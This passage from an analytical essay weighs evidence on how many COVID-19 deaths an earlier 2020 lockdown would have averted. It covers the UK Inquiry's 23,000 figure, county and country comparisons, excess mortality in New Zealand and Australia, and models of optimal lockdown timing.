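The table compares estimates for locking down one week earlier, except for China, where the estimate is for five days. I converted Knock and colleagues' interval for deaths into shares, and calculated the range for Spain from the uncertainty in the doubling time.

| Country and study | What moved | Cut-off date | Share averted | Interval |
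|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Knock and colleagues | Advice of 16 March and lockdown | 1 July | 47% of deaths | 21–67% |
| England, Arnold and colleagues | Advice of 16 March and lockdown | 1 June | 74% of cases and deaths | 73–76%, from growth estimates only |
| United States, Pei and colleagues (preprint) | All changes in transmission from 15 March | 3 May | 55% of deaths | 46–62% |
| Italy, Palladino and colleagues | Lockdown | 3 May | 44% of deaths | 38–50% |
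| Spain, from the doubling time of Steinegger and colleagues | Entire response | None | 85% of infections | 83–88% |
| China, Yang and colleagues (five days) | All interventions | End of April | about 66% of cases | – |

Differences in the assumed growth rate explain much of the variation between the estimates. With Italy's doubling time of five days, the formula gives a reduction of 62 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Palladino and colleagues found for cases. It gives 74 per cent with the doubling time of 3.6 days that Arnold and colleagues estimated for England, and 85 per cent with Spain's 2.55 days.

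These growth rates depend on the choice of data as well as on the country. Palladino and colleagues averaged growth in confirmed cases over the four weeks to 22 March. Pellis and colleagues found that Italian hospital admissions doubled every two to three days, which suggests that growth slowed during those four weeks. If so, 60 per cent is too low for a response that came a week sooner while infections were still growing at the faster, earlier rate.

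The results also depend on which changes a simulation moves to an earlier date, and a paper's description of these can mislead. Palladino and colleagues say that they moved only the lockdown. But their equation allows growth to change on just one date, so the lockdown's estimated effect includes the effects of everything else that slowed growth, such as school closures and people's own caution. Moving the lockdown earlier therefore moves all of these too. To estimate the effect of the order alone, a model has to keep the earlier changes on their original dates, as in the rough calculation that gave about 40 per cent for England.

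An early cut-off date makes the saving look smaller. On 3 May some people who would die of first-wave infections were still alive, and there were more of them in the real epidemic than in the simulated one, which had peaked lower and a week sooner. This may partly explain why Palladino and colleagues found a smaller reduction in deaths than in cases. The cut-off also matters for the United States, where daily cases in Chicago and Los Angeles were still level or rising at the cut-off. A much later date would include the second wave, which Knock and colleagues warn could have been larger after an earlier lockdown.

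None of this explains why two studies of England that both moved the advice and the lockdown a week earlier estimated reductions in deaths of 47 and 74 per cent. Care homes are probably part of the answer. Knock and colleagues attribute 28 per cent of COVID-19 deaths up to 1 August to care homes, and estimate that infections there kept rising during the lockdown. They argue that once an outbreak has started in a home, staff and residents are in such close contact that keeping further cases out makes little difference. If an earlier lockdown had saved nobody in care homes and had cut all other deaths by 74 per cent, total deaths would have fallen by 53 per cent, which is close to their estimate of 47 per cent. But it would have saved some residents, because fewer homes would have had an outbreak, so there must be other reasons for the difference as well.

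### The Inquiry's figure of 23,000

Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in November 2025, examined how the country's four governments had handled the pandemic. It contains the best-known figure in this literature, that a lockdown one week before 23 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or approximately 23,000. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* noted that the modelling dated from 2021 and that the Inquiry had not claimed that the pandemic's overall death toll would have been lower.

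The modelling is that of Knock and colleagues. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, one of the paper's authors, gave evidence to the Inquiry, which took the 48 per cent from his evidence and the paper. The 23,000 is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600. (The rounded totals in the paper give 47 per cent.)

The Inquiry expressed different levels of confidence in the number in different documents. In the main report, it "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. Hallett's statement uses "the evidence suggests", the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* uses "modelling shows", and the executive summary uses "modelling has established". Neither the statement nor the 'In Brief' summary includes an interval, so their readers could not know that the model was compatible with saving 10,000 lives or 33,000.

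Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, raised this with the Inquiry in an early 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He objected that words such as "established" overstated the figure's certainty, though he did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. He had also found that the executive summary presented 23,000 as the effect of a mandatory lockdown one week earlier, although Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March earlier too.

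In the simulated history, the government issues its advice on 9 March and orders the lockdown on 16 March. By 9 March, the real government had not yet asked people with symptoms to stay at home. To save 23,000 lives, ministers would have had to take both decisions a week sooner, but the Inquiry described only the earlier lockdown. A lockdown on 16 March without earlier advice would have saved fewer lives. For Arnold and colleagues' data, moving the lockdown alone gave a little over half the saving of moving both. The same ratio here would mean about 12,000 lives, but only a new run of the model could give a proper estimate.

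In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on the statistics in future summaries. He conceded less on the second point. He correctly observed that the paper had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures, and argued that Ferguson's clarification did not change the position. He said that Hallett used the model to illustrate a finding, based on all the written and oral evidence, that a lockdown a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives. That finding may well be right, and 12,000 would still be many thousands, but the Inquiry published a different figure.

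Two other critics, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, rejected the number altogether, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Like the regulator, they object that the model mixes the effect of legal restrictions with that of voluntary changes in behaviour. They also say that its assumptions are impossible to test and that the modelling never appeared in a scientific journal, but *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021. They add that scenario models explore "what ifs" and are not predictions. That is a good reason to avoid the word "established", but any statement about what an earlier lockdown would have done is necessarily hypothetical.

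An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the 48 per cent figure "simply not credible" because a meta-analysis pooling many studies had found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. The model simulated people responding to the advice earlier as well as an earlier legal order, so comparing its result with the meta-analysis is unfair. The comparison is a fairer criticism of the Inquiry, which attributed the whole reduction in deaths to the order.

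Wood and Wit (2021) had published a more technical criticism of the model four years before the Inquiry reported. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, they rebuilt the model from an earlier version of the paper by Knock and colleagues and changed some of its assumptions. In the original, the trend in the transmission rate could change only on 12 dates, mostly when the government made announcements or changed the rules. Wood and Wit let it follow a flexible curve instead. They also lengthened two delays that they thought Knock and colleagues had taken incorrectly from their sources. For the time from symptoms to hospital, for example, the original used a median of 4 days as though it were the mean, which Wood and Wit put at 6.5. Together, the two corrections lengthen the time from infection to hospital from 8.6 days to 12.3. The same hospital admissions then imply that people caught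 the virus nearly four days earlier, a large difference when the question is what happened in one particular week.

In their version, infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. The lockdown cannot have caused that earlier fall, so Wood and Wit concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. A more general reason they gave was that the model's transmission rate includes the effects of policy, the weather and people's own choices, and the data cannot separate these effects. They also warned that the published uncertainties in the reproduction number were too small, because the modellers had treated most of the delays as known. If the same is true of the death estimates, the real range is wider than 21 to 67 per cent.

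According to Wood and Wit, the journal version addressed some of their minor criticisms but kept the 12 dates and the shorter delays. Its estimates still put London's reproduction number below 1 before the lockdown.

Their argument seriously weakens the claim that 23,000 people died because the legal order came a week late, but it does less to weaken the claim that they died because the whole response came a week late. That second claim, like Arnold and colleagues' estimate, hardly depends on what caused the later slowdown. If the whole response was a week late, 23,000 may even be too low, since their simpler calculation gave 34,000.

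## Places that acted sooner, and how much the orders did

All of these simulations assume that an earlier response would have cut transmission as much as the real one did. Spring 2020 offers a partial check, because some places closed businesses before the virus had spread far, while others waited until weeks into an outbreak. If delay is as harmful as the simulations suggest, the places that waited should have had far more deaths.

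They did have more, but the difference per day of delay is often much smaller than in the simulations, and it is hard to tell how much of it the orders caused.

### American counties

Amuedo-Dorantes, Kaushal and Muchow (2021), in *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality*, compared about 3,100 US counties from 15 February to 23 April 2020. They dated each county's response by its first order to stay at home or close non-essential businesses. Because the virus reached some counties weeks before others, they counted the days between that order and the first day on which the county's infections doubled from one day to the next. New York's statewide order came 15 days after that day in New York City, but before it in Saratoga County.

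Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in deaths after the order in fast counties with the change in slow ones. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant in a county, such as the age of its residents. They also adjusted for testing and for how quickly each county adopted other measures, such as closing schools. Acting one day earlier lowered the daily death rate by 1.9 per cent. The working-paper version, *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2020), had put the figure at 2.4 per cent.

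Issuing an order a day earlier lowered the death rate more where the first wave was worst, by 4.8 per cent in nine northeastern states (7.6 per cent in the working paper) compared with 1.5 per cent elsewhere. The reduction was 4.4 per cent in counties where most voters had not backed Donald Trump in 2016, and 1.5 per cent where most had. Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues suggest that people in Republican counties followed the orders less closely. But those counties also tended to have later outbreaks, so there were fewer deaths by 23 April for an early order to prevent.

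A Bayesian study covered 882 counties, home to about 71 per cent of Americans, where deaths had begun early enough to leave at least a week of data before 20 April. The researchers fitted a curve to each county's daily deaths and let it bend 14 days after the stay-at-home order, by an amount that depended on how early the order had come. In this model, issuing the orders ten days earlier would have meant 15,700 fewer deaths by 20 April (95 per cent credible interval 11,350 to 18,950), and issuing them ten days later would have meant 14,700 more (9,100 to 21,500).

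A repeat of the analysis replaced the date of the order with the day on which visits to schools, restaurants, bars, parks and similar places had fallen by half. Moving that day ten days earlier prevented 15,550 deaths, and moving it ten days later added 21,100.

### Germany, Switzerland and the rest of Europe

Officials often issue an order because the local outbreak is getting worse, which makes it hard to separate the order's effect from the course of the outbreak that prompted it. Huber and Langen (2020), in *Timing matters*, avoided part of this problem by studying closures that Germany and Switzerland introduced nationally within a few days. The virus had reached some regions earlier than others, so the same closures came at a later stage of those regions' outbreaks.

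Huber and Langen compared regions the same number of days after confirmed infections reached one per 10,000 people. In Germany, 81 counties passed that level more than three days before shops closed (the late group), and 52 reached it at least three days afterwards (the early group). After 28 days, the late group had about 0.6 more deaths per 10,000 people than the early group, or about one more when estimated with a more flexible method. Huber and Langen estimate that acting early in the late counties would have prevented between 1,283 and 2,080 deaths over four weeks. When they measured delay in days, each extra day added 0.04 to 0.05 deaths per 10,000, with a wide margin of error.

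The Swiss comparison covered only 26 cantons and Liechtenstein. Six weeks into their outbreaks, the late cantons had one to two more deaths and almost four more hospital admissions per 10,000 people than the early ones. The researchers also compared Basel-Stadt, where the closures came on the twelfth day of its outbreak, with a weighted average of 11 other cantons that had closed earlier in theirs, and found a similar difference in deaths.

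The early German counties were about a third as densely populated as the late ones, and their cases initially grew about a fifth as fast. Huber and Langen adjusted for both, but the groups were so different that the results depend heavily on the adjustment. The closures were also timed nationally, and Germans everywhere saw the same news from Italy, so the closures and the public's alarm both came late in the outbreak for counties that were hit early. The comparison therefore measures the cost of a late response as a whole, without showing how much the closures contributed.

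*Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality* (Fuller, Hakim and colleagues, 2021), a CDC study, compared 37 European countries. It used the University of Oxford's index, which runs from 0 to 100, to measure how strict each government's rules were when daily deaths first reached 0.02 per 100,000 people. After adjusting for the date, hospital beds, age, population density and wealth, the study found that each additional point on the index was associated with 0.55 fewer total deaths per 100,000 by 30 June 2020 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.82).

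The United Kingdom had the lowest score, 16.7, on 16 March. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the 26 countries that scored below 80 would have had 74,139 fewer deaths, 22,776 of them in the United Kingdom, if they had scored 80. The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 is similar only by coincidence, because it is for the same response a week sooner rather than much stricter rules on a given date.

None of the eleven countries that scored above 80 reached the threshold before 20 March. By then, their governments and citizens had been able to watch Italy's hospitals for weeks. Adjusting for the date helps, but it cannot fully separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of public fear.

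### Why the county estimates are so low

If acting one day sooner brings a reduction of 1.9 or 2.4 per cent, acting a week sooner brings one of 13 or 16 per cent. In most of the simulations, the reduction for a week is 50 to 70 per cent. The table shows the main estimates on both scales. The conversion for the 882 counties is based on an assumed national total of roughly 40,000 deaths by 20 April.

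| Estimate | Share averted by one day | Share averted by one week |
|---|---|---|
| US counties, Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues | 1.9% | 13% |
| The same, working paper | 2.4% | 16% |
| Northeastern counties only | 4.8% | 29% |
| 882 US counties, orders moved ten days earlier | about 5% | about 30% |
| England, simulation by Knock and colleagues | 9% | 47% |
| United States, simulation by Pei and colleagues | 11% | 55% |

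The first three rows overstate the effect found in the county study. Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues calculated the 1.9 per cent by dividing the estimated fall in daily deaths, 0.0013 per 100,000 people, by the average over the whole period, 0.070. That average includes February, when hardly anyone was dying. The fall applies only from two weeks after an order, when death rates were much higher, so it is a smaller percentage of the deaths on those days.

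Much of the gap probably arises because the study stopped counting deaths on 23 April. The study's own check on its results showed a clear break in deaths about four weeks after an order, and counties that acted after 26 March had not reached that point by then. For the more than 800 counties that acted between 31 March and 6 April, the two-week lag left at most ten days of deaths to compare.

The way the study measures speed also makes the effect look smaller. On average, counties acted 31 days before their infections first doubled, and many acted much earlier. Acting 31 days ahead instead of 30 saves almost no one, because there is hardly any virus to stop. The study fits one straight line through these counties and New York City, so the average effect of a day's delay looks small. The date of the first doubling is also partly a matter of chance, since a county with one known case needs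 only one more to double its count. Random errors like this usually make an estimated effect smaller.

Confounding could bias the result in either direction. Counties that acted late had an average of 470,000 residents, compared with 61,000 for those that acted early, and were about seven times as densely populated. The virus may have spread faster in the late counties regardless of policy, which would make delay look more harmful than it was. But if officials acted because deaths were rising, their orders would look less effective than they were, and Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues think this biases their estimate downwards.

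Fuller and colleagues cite a comparison of 37 countries by Piovani and colleagues, which found that closing schools and banning gatherings a week earlier could have reduced deaths over the first wave by 44 per cent. This estimate comes from real places but is close to those from simulations, which makes it more likely that the county figures are low because of the short period and the measure of speed, rather than a general flaw in simulations.

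### Why ten days' delay cost no more than ten days' earliness saved

As the figures for England showed, when deaths grow exponentially, a delay adds more deaths than acting earlier by the same amount of time prevents. If deaths double every week, acting ten days later should add 2.7 times as many deaths as acting ten days earlier prevents. In the 882 counties the two numbers were almost equal, at 14,700 and 15,700.

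The cut-off date can explain most of this. A typical stay-at-home order came around 27 March, so in the model it began to affect deaths about 10 April. An order ten days later would have begun to affect them on 20 April, the day the count stopped. The count therefore includes the extra growth but leaves out the long decline from a higher peak, when most of the additional deaths would occur.

If daily deaths double every week until 10 April and then stay level, a ten-day delay in the order raises the total on 20 April by 35 per cent, while issuing the order ten days earlier lowers it by 44 per cent. Acting early therefore prevents more deaths than delay adds, the reverse of the usual pattern. Visits to public places halved about five days before the orders, so shifting that fall instead leaves five more days for the extra deaths from delay to appear. The same calculation then gives a rise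 of 62 per cent and a fall of 48 per cent. In the study's results, likewise, delay added more deaths than acting early prevented only when the researchers moved the fall in visits.

If deaths had doubled every three days, delay would have added far more deaths, even with this cut-off. In the study's curves, growth can slow before an order takes effect, which limits how many deaths a delay can add.

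### Had people already changed their behaviour?

The data from the 882 counties suggest that Americans started staying at home before the orders. On the day of the order, visits had already fallen by 66 to 70 per cent, and in four counties out of five they were at most 10 per cent above the lowest level they would reach. Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues argue the opposite, citing Alexander and Karger's finding that movement fell sharply the day after stay-at-home orders took effect and not before.

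Not all of the drop in visits was voluntary. The count includes visits to schools, restaurants and bars, many of which governments had already closed before issuing stay-at-home orders, usually the last in a quick series of measures. The figures are good evidence that the final order added little to the drop, but weaker evidence that people would have stayed at home without any orders.

The statistician Simon Wood made the most careful case that infections in Britain fell before the lockdown, in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020). He worked backwards from deaths to infections. He used three studies, covering 99 fatal cases in total, in which death came an average of 18 to 20 days after symptoms, and added the time between infection and symptoms.

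Wood searched for a curve of daily infections that would reproduce the deaths when each day's infections were spread over the following weeks in the right proportions. Moving the curve of deaths back by three or four weeks would not have worked, because some patients die much sooner than others, which makes the peak in deaths broader than the peak in infections. Many jagged infection curves can reproduce the deaths, so he required a smooth one. He repeated the calculation with 100 versions of the time from infection to death, because data from 99 patients left that time quite uncertain.

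He found that fatal infections were falling substantially before the lockdown, and that the reproduction number was probably already below 1. In Sweden, which never locked down, infections began to fall only a day or two later than in Britain.

A smooth curve could produce an early peak by mistake. To check, Wood simulated an epidemic that doubled every three days until the lockdown and then dropped at once by 80 per cent. His method put the peak two or three days before the lockdown, when it should have been the day before. He then relaxed the smoothing around that date until the method got the simulated epidemic right. Applying the relaxed smoothing to the real deaths moved the most likely peak by only one day, still before the lockdown. Improvements in hospital care could shift it by up to another day. A later antibody survey, REACT-2, which dated infections from when people's symptoms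 began, also supports an early peak.

Flaxman and colleagues, at Imperial College, had reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. In their model, infections rose until the eve of lockdown. But the model, much like Knock and colleagues', tied changes in transmission to government measures, and it gave more weight to a few large changes than to several small ones. When Wood let the reproduction number vary smoothly in the same model, infections again fell before the lockdown.

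### Replies to Wood

Wood says that an epidemiologist who reviewed the paper for a journal thought its substance appeared correct but opposed publishing it because readers might conclude that lockdowns were unnecessary. That is a poor reason to reject a paper, but the reviewer also made a better objection. When people suddenly cut their contacts, new infections drop at once, but if each case still infects more than one other person, the numbers soon rise again. Infections could therefore have fallen briefly before the lockdown and then started growing again without it. Wood added his estimate of the reproduction number to answer this.

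Other estimates differ from his. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* estimates that R fell below 1 in early April in all four nations. But it uses 28-day windows, which are too coarse to resolve a difference of a few days.

Wood's analysis does not rule out a large effect from the lockdown. His estimated reproduction number fell further after it began, and he says that he cannot show what would have happened without it. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues accept that lockdowns reduce transmission and dispute only that they were necessary to make infections fall. They point out that governments use lockdowns as a last resort, while cases or deaths are still rising. A lockdown will therefore nearly always be the last measure before the decline, whether or not it caused the decline.

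In *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025), the mathematician Oliver Johnson replied that a lockdown can save many lives even when infections would have fallen anyway. His example was England's third lockdown, in early 2021. Daily deaths fell by 28 per cent a week from a peak of 1,328 on 19 January, and 33,773 people died over the next 100 days. If deaths had fallen by only 10 per cent a week, the total would have been 65,100. The 10 per cent is illustrative, so the difference of about 31,000 is not an estimate of lives saved. But the argument also applies to the first wave, since most of its infections came after the peak.

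### The meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke

The figure of about 3 per cent that UnHerd used against the Inquiry comes from three economists, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke. In January 2022 they estimated that lockdowns in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 by 0.2 per cent on average, and later revised this to 3.2 per cent. They pooled studies that compared death rates under stricter and looser rules, and excluded simulations. They believe people protect themselves when they see danger, so compulsion adds little.

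Epidemiologists objected to the definition of a lockdown, which included any compulsory measure. Samir Bhatt pointed out that this would make a mask mandate a lockdown. Neil Ferguson noted that, by that definition, the United Kingdom had been in lockdown continuously since March 2020. He also criticised the statistical methods. Because governments impose restrictions when deaths are already rising, a study that mishandles the lag between infections and deaths will make strict places look worse than they were.

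These are serious problems, but we could learn little about delay from the meta-analysis even without them. It estimates how much compulsory rules added when governments actually imposed them, and it leaves out studies of timing alone.

### Earlier caution and earlier orders

There is good evidence that reducing contacts sooner saves lives, whatever prompts people to do it. The evidence includes the simulations, the German and Swiss comparisons, and the version of the 882-county study that changed the timing of the fall in visits. *Social Distancing Associations with COVID-19 Infection and Mortality Are Modified by Crowding*, which measured distancing directly, also found fewer infections and deaths in US counties where people distanced more, though the benefit was smaller in poorer and more crowded counties. According to Wood, the changes of mid-March were probably enough to reverse the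 growth of the British epidemic, which would have been much smaller if they had come a week earlier.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier legal orders would have made people change their behaviour sooner. Huber and Langen found no sign that curfews in 149 German counties reduced deaths beyond what a national ban on groups of more than two had achieved. They also cite studies in which orders did matter. In one, US stay-at-home orders raised the share of people who stayed at home all day by 5 to 10 per cent and cut total cases by 44 per cent after three weeks. Another estimated that peak hospital admissions in Denmark and Norway would have more than doubled if they had followed Sweden's milder policy.

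Evidence that a late order did little does not show that an earlier one would have done little. By the time most American stay-at-home orders took effect, visits had almost stopped falling, so the orders could do little to reduce them further. Orders that took effect ten days earlier could have done much more. The same is true of England, where on Wood's account infections had started to fall before the lockdown began, but were probably still growing rapidly a week earlier.

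Texas offers something close to a test of acting sooner, because some counties issued their own stay-at-home orders before the state did. In a study by Dave and colleagues, described in *Creatures of the state?*, growth in cases in those counties fell by 19 to 26 percentage points within two and a half weeks. Large, dense urban counties accounted for almost all of the drop. The later statewide order brought relatively little further benefit.

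Those counties chose to act early, and their residents may have been unusually willing to comply. A national order in England on 16 March would have applied to everyone, including people who had not yet seen much reason to stay at home.

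## When acting earlier is not better

The argument for acting immediately is that a response k days late faces exp(rk) times the harm. This justifies responding now only if the people saved by an early response won't die of the same disease later, the government can keep the response going for as long as necessary, and little is lost if the threat turns out not to be real. So even if a lockdown on 16 March would have cut infections sharply that spring, England should not necessarily have ordered one.

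### Deaths prevented and deaths postponed

A lockdown stops people from infecting one another but doesn't make anyone immune. If contacts return to normal when it ends, the epidemic starts growing again. This rebound can be larger after an earlier lockdown, because more people can still catch the virus.

Without restrictions, an epidemic shrinks only once enough people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other. If a case infects R₀ people when nobody is immune, the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R₀, the herd immunity threshold. Knock and colleagues put R₀ in England at 2.8, which gives a threshold of 64 per cent. By December 2020 no English region had reached 23 per cent. England would have left lockdown with enough susceptible people for a much larger epidemic than the one it had just had, whichever week in March the government had chosen to lock down.

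Even this limited immunity helped infections fall in November 2020, when England locked down again but kept schools open. Knock and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number was 0.88 during that lockdown and would have been 1.05 (95 per cent credible interval 0.97 to 1.14) if nobody had gained immunity in the first wave, in which case infections would probably have kept rising. If an earlier lockdown in March had halved that immunity, the reproduction number in November would have been about 0.97, by a rough calculation, and infections would hardly have fallen.

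Knock and colleagues therefore warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, though they add that earlier restrictions in the autumn could have avoided this. The outcome would have depended on how ministers timed the second lockdown. If they had kept the same date, some of the 23,000 people saved in the spring would have died in the autumn or winter. If they had waited for hospital admissions to reach a certain level, the lockdown would have come sooner, because admissions would have risen to that level faster in a less immune population.

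The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure covers only the first wave, and the UK's total of 227,000 deaths by 2023 depended on many later events, as the BBC pointed out. The Inquiry also found that ministers were slow again that autumn, and that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary. The government was late twice, so it might well have been late in the autumn even if it had acted promptly in March.

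*Time, Space and Social Interactions* (Scala, Flori and colleagues, 2021) models an extreme case of rebound, in which Italy lifts its lockdown all at once and everyone returns to their old habits. In the model, a lockdown that came too early delayed the epidemic without making it any less severe, and stronger lockdowns led to stronger rebounds. At the model's R₀ of 3.5, a lockdown that cut transmission by about 70 per cent would stop the epidemic growing, but growth would resume at full strength once the restrictions ended.

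They describe this as a worst case, but their estimate of the real lockdown's effect is also doubtful. They fitted it to the 15 days after the lockdown began and concluded that transmission had halved. That would have left the reproduction number at about 1.7, and infections would have kept rising, but Italy's epidemic shrank that spring. Most cases reported in those 15 days came from infections before the lockdown, so the data could show little of its effect.

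As a way out, Scala and colleagues suggest holding transmission near the critical level until a vaccine is ready. Acting early prevents deaths rather than postponing them only if something changes before the virus returns, and in England treatment did improve. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infections that were fatal fell from 1.00 per cent at the start of the first wave to 0.79 per cent by its end, as doctors gained experience and hospitals came under less pressure. These national figures understate the improvement because the virus had meanwhile spread from London to regions with older populations. Within regions, the share fell by between 30 per cent in the North West and 45 per cent in the East of England.

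Vaccination made a larger difference, but it began only in December 2020, about nine months after the first lockdown, and took months to reach most people. An early lockdown in March could not, on its own, keep people safe for that long. In spring 2021, by contrast, all four UK governments delayed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated.

### New Zealand and Australia after reopening

New Zealand and Australia came closer than England to responding early and keeping it up. They closed their borders in March 2020, kept infections very low for most of the next two years, and reopened after vaccinating most adults. If this response had merely postponed deaths, their death totals should have caught up with those of other countries after reopening.

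The best measure for this comparison is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict. It includes COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed and deaths from delayed treatment, and subtracts deaths that restrictions prevented, such as those from influenza. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for 34 countries, using trends from 2015 to 2019. The table gives its estimates per 100,000 people.

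| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −45 | −16 | 40 | 8 | −22 | −35 |
| Australia | −16 | 15 | 81 | 38 | 39 | 158 |
| England and Wales | 119 | 85 | 64 | 66 | 32 | 366 |

Deaths rose clearly in both Australia and New Zealand in 2022, but neither country's cumulative excess death rate caught up with that of England and Wales. Australia had about 205 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than England and Wales at the end of 2021 and 208 fewer at the end of 2024, while New Zealand's advantage grew.

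Some people whom early action saved might have been so frail that they would have died of something else within a year or two. If this were common, the countries with the most COVID-19 deaths should have had unusually few deaths afterwards. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant pattern of this kind only in Greece, Latvia and Poland, where lower mortality afterwards offset 10 to 21 per cent of the earlier excess deaths.

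New Zealand's total is less certain than the table suggests. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) estimates 2,849 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or 2.0 per cent more than expected (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3). The team's estimate rose from 0.7 per cent because a new census found fewer old people than officials had assumed, which lowered the expected number of deaths. Depending on the choice of baseline years, the central estimate ranges from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more.

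Gibson (2023) estimates excess mortality at about 4 per cent. He argues that other researchers overestimated expected deaths by assuming that the population would keep growing as fast as it had before the border closed. By his measure, several developed countries did better than New Zealand. Plank and colleagues reply that his method ignores changes in the population's age structure and so exaggerates the excess. But even 4 per cent is well below the nearly 10 per cent they cite for many comparable countries.

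Age differences between countries explain little of the contrast. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) adjusted the figures for 32 countries to a standard age distribution, and their ranking hardly changed.

Geography is harder to dismiss, because both countries are islands and could close their borders more easily than most. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a comparison of 193 jurisdictions, excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 averaged 65 per 100,000 for islands and 194 for other places. The average was −2 for the five jurisdictions with an explicit policy of excluding or eliminating the virus. But the comparison ends before most of those five reopened, so it can't show whether they had only postponed deaths.

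Hong Kong also eliminated the virus but used the time this gained less well. It recorded only 211 local COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, then had about 13,500 excess deaths in 2022 (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*). That is 184 per 100,000 people, compared with 40 in New Zealand that year. Few of Hong Kong's older people were vaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived. The share of cases that were fatal roughly tripled in the peak weeks, probably because hospitals were overwhelmed.

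Chen and colleagues estimate 268 excess deaths per 100,000 in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022. Hong Kong's rate may still have been lower, although the two studies calculate expected deaths differently. Omicron also happened to be less severe than earlier variants, and a government that holds out for two years has no guarantee that the next variant will be milder.

None of these places shows what would have happened if England had locked down a week earlier and done everything else the same. But they do show that early action can prevent deaths for good when a government keeps infections low until people are vaccinated.

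### A lockdown that can last only twenty days

A government may not be able to keep restrictions going for that long, because people may stop complying or money may run out. If a country can endure only a fixed length of lockdown, it has to decide when to use that time, and starting as soon as possible can be a mistake.

Britton and Leskelä (2022), in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, modelled a government with a fixed limit on its total restrictions, measured as strength multiplied by duration. Cutting contacts by 75 per cent for 20 days counts as 15 units, as does cutting them by 37.5 per cent for 40 days. Britton and Leskelä proved that one lockdown at the greatest possible strength, started at the right moment, leads to fewer total infections than any other plan within the limit.

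Britton and Leskelä simulated a country of 10 million people where 1,000 are infectious on the first day. Each infectious person infects three others if nobody is immune, and people stay infectious for five days on average. With no restrictions, 94.0 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease. The best time to start a 20-day lockdown at 75 per cent strength is day 23.6, which reduces the total to 75.8 per cent. Starting a week too early loses much of this benefit, and they describe starting too early as about as bad as starting too late.

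Adding restrictions can even do harm. Extending the lockdown from 20 to 27 days by starting it a week earlier raised infections by a fifth, to 90.7 per cent of people.

This happens because almost everyone is still susceptible when an early lockdown ends. As long as few people are immune, a lockdown of length T delays the epidemic by about the same amount whenever it starts. Infections shrink at a rate d for T days instead of growing at a rate r, which delays the epidemic by T × (1 + d/r) days. At the rates of England's first wave, a two-week lockdown delays the epidemic by 16 or 17 days, after which it continues as before.

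Near the peak, a lockdown can prevent infections permanently. In the model, an unrestricted epidemic with an R₀ of 3 starts to shrink once two-thirds of people have been infected. But so many people are infectious by then that the virus goes on to infect another 27 per cent of the population. A lockdown at the peak stops much of this overshoot, but it can't bring the total below about two-thirds, because the epidemic would start growing again when the lockdown ended.

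British government scientists gave similar advice early in 2020. According to the BBC, Hallett found that they advised against restrictions until the spread was nearer its peak, to help build up immunity. Waiting makes sense if a country can endure only a few weeks of restrictions and no vaccine is coming.

If 75.8 per cent of a population the size of England's caught the virus and 1 per cent of them died, there would still be about 430,000 deaths, nearly nine times as many as in the actual first wave. At the peak of the simulation, 29 per cent of the population is infectious. At the hospital admission rate that Knock and colleagues estimated for England, around 80,000 people would then need to be admitted to hospital each day, so many more than 1 per cent of those infected would probably die.

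A lower peak requires an earlier start, even if that means more infections overall. When Britton and Leskelä used the same budget to minimise the peak, restrictions began on day 17 and lasted 36.6 days. At the peak, 7.5 per cent of people were infectious, but 84.3 per cent were eventually infected.

The disadvantage of starting early depends on the fixed budget. Britton and Leskelä proved that extending a lockdown at the end never increases total infections. If a government can start sooner without having to stop sooner, an early start doesn't have this disadvantage. They also say that the best strategy could be very different if a vaccine were on its way or if people would accept restrictions for a very long time. Their equations never let the number of infected people reach zero, so they can't represent a country that eliminates the virus.

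England could keep restrictions in place for much longer than 20 days. It had three national lockdowns within a year, with weaker rules in between, and the first lasted until infections had fallen a long way. The model applies better to short lockdowns with an end date set in advance, such as the two-week "firebreak" that began in Wales on 23 October 2020. Such a lockdown mainly gains time, and the government needs a plan for what follows.

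### When it pays to wait for better information

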